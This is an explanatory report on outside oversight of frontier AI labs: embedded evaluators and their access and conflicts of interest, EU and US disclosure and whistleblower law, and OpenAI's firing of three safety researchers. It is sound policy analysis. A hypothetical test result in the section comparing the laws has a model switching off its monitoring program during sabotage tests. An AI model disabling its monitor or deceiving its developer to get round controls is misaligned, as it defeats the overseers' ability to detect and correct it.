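Apollo is looking for this kind of fault, so it would have a good chance of finding it if the training run was among those OpenAI had agreed to show. It could publish its conclusion, though perhaps without the supporting evidence. The employee's story would be harder to publish. If OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo would need other proof, such as a dated message, and nobody on the team can search Slack for one. Apollo could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers might not learn that it concerned a month's delay.

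METR's assessment at OpenAI would catch the fault only if it affected the one run METR is studying. Transluce might notice the model's behaviour in a transcript, but it cannot publish results about a model while that model is internal-only. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would receive Transluce's complete findings and could act on them. Goodfire would presumably tell OpenAI's researchers, who might well fix the grader faster than anyone else could.

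Whether an evaluator can disclose redactions affects how much a reassuring report is worth. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of having a serious problem, and an evaluator would find it half the time. If the company cannot remove the finding, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If the company would always remove the finding without telling readers, every report looks clean and the chance stays at 20 per cent. Readers then learn nothing about the risk from a clean report, however good the evaluator's work was. A notice of redaction prevents this, but companies also redact harmless details, so the notice is most useful when it indicates how much the missing material matters.

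### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which organisations to admit. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for people who will handle unreleased models. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable, and Anthropic's tiers may strengthen that reason, because the company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after seeing its current review.

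Companies' bargaining power can affect even terms they have already agreed to. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it received only four. At least 20 are often necessary under AEF-1, the evaluators' own list of minimum conditions for independent work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

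Accenture is the clearest example of a commercial conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The two companies also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. A harsh report by Faculty could make those tools harder to sell. NPR found that the companies did not mention the potential conflict in their press releases.

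Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, says that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone does not disqualify an evaluator. But since 2002, US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, because the extra business gave them a reason to be lenient. No comparable rule covers AI evaluators. It is also unclear how much Faculty will see. In September, NPR reported that the Accenture team would have employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said that its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access.

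More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling, as minimum conditions, for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators have argued, apparently in the same letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that condition. The rule is sound, though it would benefit the non-profits that stand to win the work instead.

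METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, which removes the most obvious pressure. But it acknowledges that it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it uses their products for free and works with their unreleased models. It also acknowledges that it shares a research centre with some company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs.

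Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Only a few dozen organisations do this work. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably met. A rule against all personal connections might exclude everyone competent to do the evaluation. METR's disclosures are a reasonable substitute, although readers still can't tell from them how much the relationships affect its judgement.

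### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. In both cases, the outsiders work on the premises, see confidential records and talk to staff, so they can notice a problem as it develops instead of reading about it in a quarterly report.

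In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialists disagreed about the value of the agreement. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests. METR can use AI to read more of the documents, but its inquiry at OpenAI showed that AI used this way makes mistakes its users may not notice.

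A bank examiner's authority comes from law, while METR's comes from a contract that Anthropic chose to sign. This difference is harder to fix than the difference in numbers. A bank cannot pick its examiners, decline to renew their access or withhold a kind of document because it is commercially sensitive. US law lets banks show examiners privileged legal advice without losing the privilege in court. The same protection for METR would remove one of Anthropic's better reasons for withholding such advice. If examiners find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only tell Anthropic and the public.

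Banks also pay for part of their supervision through fees to the regulator. These fees cause less trouble than Anthropic's payments to Accenture, because a bank that dislikes its examiners' conclusions cannot hire different examiners.

METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings, while examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential. The public accepts that confidentiality because the regulator can act on its behalf. METR has no regulator to enforce its findings, so the public relies more on what it publishes, and each redaction is a greater loss than it would be in banking.

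Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. Bank regulators rotate examiners partly for this reason. METR's team may be especially prone to this because it sits with Anthropic's staff and apart from most of its own colleagues. Regular reviews by METR staff who have not been embedded would help, but those reviewers would need permission to see the evidence.

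### Google, Meta and xAI

The accord's other signatories appear to have done less. Google and Meta joined METR's four-company exercise in early 2026, but neither appears to have announced a resident team since. xAI, now SpaceXAI, did not take part in that exercise. Its main public commitment to outside evaluation is its signature on the accord, though its founder, Elon Musk, also posted "Dario is right" in response to Amodei's essay.

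Transluce's pilot at OpenAI was due to start in early December and should end in mid-January 2027. If Apollo's four months began with its announcement, they run until mid-March. Its two reports will be the first real test of whether OpenAI lets embedded evaluators publish unfavourable conclusions with enough evidence for readers to judge them.

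## What law requires and what employees may say

METR and Apollo work inside OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to let them in. Outsiders can also get information without a company's agreement, if a law requires the company to disclose it or an employee decides to speak. The public currently doesn't learn much about unreleased models in either of these ways, because companies disclose most of the sensitive detail to regulators, and the laws that protect employees mostly cover what they tell officials and their own managers.

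### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. A company can follow the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it meets these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

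Under the safety chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception could become a loophole, because few organisations do this work and the company judges who is qualified. But a company that uses it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty about the risk.

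Charnock and colleagues used their levels AL1 to AL3 to interpret the Code's wording. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Its appendix lists things evaluators may need, including activations, the chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company can still decide that a particular test does not require them.

Signatories give the fullest account to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They send it a report on each model and attach the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality obligations allow. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

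Independent researchers gain more from the Code than from any American law. After a release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow rules much like those in Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour proposal. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. These promises would give researchers the legal and technical protection that companies' own policies mostly lack. But each company sets the criteria for choosing applicants, and the exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

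The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. A company cannot refuse just because the information is a trade secret, but officials and experts must keep it confidential. An academic on such a team might see more than almost any other outsider but could not freely publish it.

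The Act is much weaker on models that stay inside a company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it might not cover models that staff use only internally. A company planning to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission once training passes a computing threshold, but the notice reveals little beyond the model's existence.

### California, New York and Illinois

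California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

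More sensitive information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report that combines incidents and omits the companies' names.

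A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, which lets the attorney general check a redaction later. Unlike with METR's study of Anthropic, nobody independent tells readers whether the missing text affects the conclusions.

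New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Since its amendment in 2026, it has followed California's law closely, including in its rules on what companies publish and may redact. Companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These could fill the largest gap in the other two states' laws, because auditors can check a company's claims against its records, which readers of the published framework cannot do. The benefit to the public will depend on what the auditors can see and publish, terms that METR and Apollo had to negotiate for themselves.

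Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. This would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, give people a way to report auditors' misconduct, and set rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules would be relevant to arrangements like Accenture's at Anthropic. Neither bill was designed to give independent researchers access to a model.

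### The federal bill

The closest federal equivalent to these laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's office says the bill's duties would increase with the size of the developer.

Under a proposal summarised by Lori Trahan's office (2026), all frontier developers would publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks when they release the model. They would report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary, and large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The government would license private organisations to audit the largest developers, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

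Companies could redact the public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is worryingly broad. A company might need to hide how a filter detects dangerous requests, but it could also cite this ground to remove evidence that the filter works badly.

The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law.

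Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 she released an outline that would let state laws be stricter than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. METR's study of Anthropic gives a good reason to add those audits. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

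The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its supporters will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and some have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee with subpoena power could demand a company's incident records without a new statute.

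### One test result under each law

Suppose a company tests a model on 100 simulated office tasks designed to elicit sabotage, and in three of them the model switches off the program that monitors it. Only the company's staff can use the model, and the company has no plans to release it.

In California, this result would not count as a critical safety incident, because the legal definition covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls but excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The state would hear about the result only if the company considered it relevant to catastrophic risk from internal use, and even then the summary might include only a sentence about it. If the model deceived its developer like this during real work, in a way that showed catastrophic risk had materially increased, the company would have to report it within 15 days.

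The table compares the laws. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Law | Would a regulator learn of the result? | Would an auditor or evaluator? | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | If the company later sells the model in Europe, in its report to the AI Office | If the company later prepares the model for the European market | Perhaps a summary, after release |
| California SB 53 | Perhaps, in a summary of risks from internal use | Not under this law | Only after release, if at all |
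| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Within 72 hours, but only if it counts as an incident | Not under this law | Only after release, if at all |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | – | If the annual audit covers the test | – |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | If it shows a catastrophic risk from a large developer's model | Perhaps, at the largest developers | Only after release, if at all |

While the model stays in-house, an independent researcher would learn nothing under the EU, California or New York rules. California's regulator is better informed than it was in 2025, when it depended entirely on what companies volunteered, but it still receives a summary written by the company, which decides what is important enough to include. The people who ran the test know the full result, so what they are allowed to say about it is important.

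### Agreements that keep employees quiet

Employees of AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements, promising not to reveal the company's private information. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. These can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May 2024, it said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers, and that it would release former employees from the clause unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other (Portfolio, *Visszavonta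 vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI*, 2024). That exception could still have covered people who negotiated their own exits, who may have been senior enough to know a lot.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that restrict criticism about risk, support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed, provided they avoided releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

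If a company drops its non-disparagement clauses, a former employee can call it reckless, but confidentiality may still prevent them from revealing the test result that led to this view, leaving the public with only an opinion. Current employees may also face limits on what they publish. Miles Brundage, later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, said on leaving OpenAI in October 2024 that it had increasingly restricted his research papers, according to Fortune (2024). He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he did not work for an AI company, because they often dismiss such claims from the industry as hype.

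### Why warnings about lawful conduct are often unprotected

In the US, private employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government. An employee who speaks up therefore needs the protection of a specific statute, and most whistleblower statutes protect reports that someone has broken the law.

Protecting employees who report lawbreaking works fairly well in industries with detailed safety rules. A nuclear engineer who reports a skipped inspection can usually point to the rule that required it. But few laws say how carefully a company must test an AI model before its staff use it. If managers cut the testing from four weeks to one, they may have made a terrible decision without breaking any law. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained about this gap.

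Trade-secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who thinks a secret model design is dangerous but legal does not get this protection.

Disclosure laws can indirectly help employees who report safety problems. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a broken safety promise can become a violation of law that an employee may report. A vague framework offers less protection because it is harder for an employee to show that the company broke it. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

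SB 53 also protects some warnings about conduct that is lawful but dangerous. Employees can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with authority to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Companies may not retaliate against them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. New York's general employment law also protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific public danger.

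The main weakness of SB 53 is that it protects only some employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who comes across an alarming log may not qualify, and neither may a contractor. Calling these protections an illusion goes too far, since the law covers the people most likely to see evidence of safety problems. But it protects only disclosures to officials or people inside the company, so an employee who gives the same information to METR, a journalist or an academic cannot rely on it.

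Proving retaliation is also difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

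The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, but they must still be reporting a breach of EU law.

Congress has been considering broader protection since May 2025, when Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger to the public. The last category would cover warnings about lawful conduct at companies of any size. Including contractors might help some embedded evaluators, if the law counted them as contractors.

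Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5. It offers no financial reward, unlike the programme for reporting securities fraud, so an employee with valuable shares would still have a lot to lose by speaking. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire in January unless it passes. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act also had a section on protecting AI whistleblowers, according to the contents of *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, so the idea has support from both parties in both chambers.

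### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read models' chains of thought. In July, Wang and more than a thousand other staff at AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development.

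The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On September 1, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Greenblatt had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry for METR, which has since hired him.

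Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. The three researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says he did send Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, but only after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

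OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

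Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their contact with outsiders as a reason for firing them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story, Balesni says the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He calls this reason a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

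Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had needed that access for earlier work and says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but did not make clear what was.

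Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, which would be reasonable if the evidence involved other people or trade secrets. The spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal for this use, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. But a decision is hard to challenge when the employer gives its reason only verbally. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers.

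The company's history helps explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real problem was his taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI did tell him explicitly what he had allegedly done wrong.

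SB 53 would probably not have protected the three researchers' conversations with Greenblatt or METR, because neither is a government authority or someone inside OpenAI with power to act. But Balesni had also discussed his proposal internally with a board member and a senior executive, and those conversations could be protected if he was a covered employee who reasonably believed that the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI might then have to prove its reasons in court.

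### After the dismissals

In a letter published on October 8, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promises on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their worry that the company's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak later said that colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly.

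OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13, including what the three had shared and with whom. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.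 The October letter has no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but METR became one of the company's embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo partly answers the request for clear rules, but it limits which employees Apollo can speak to freely, which may not be what the three researchers had hoped for.
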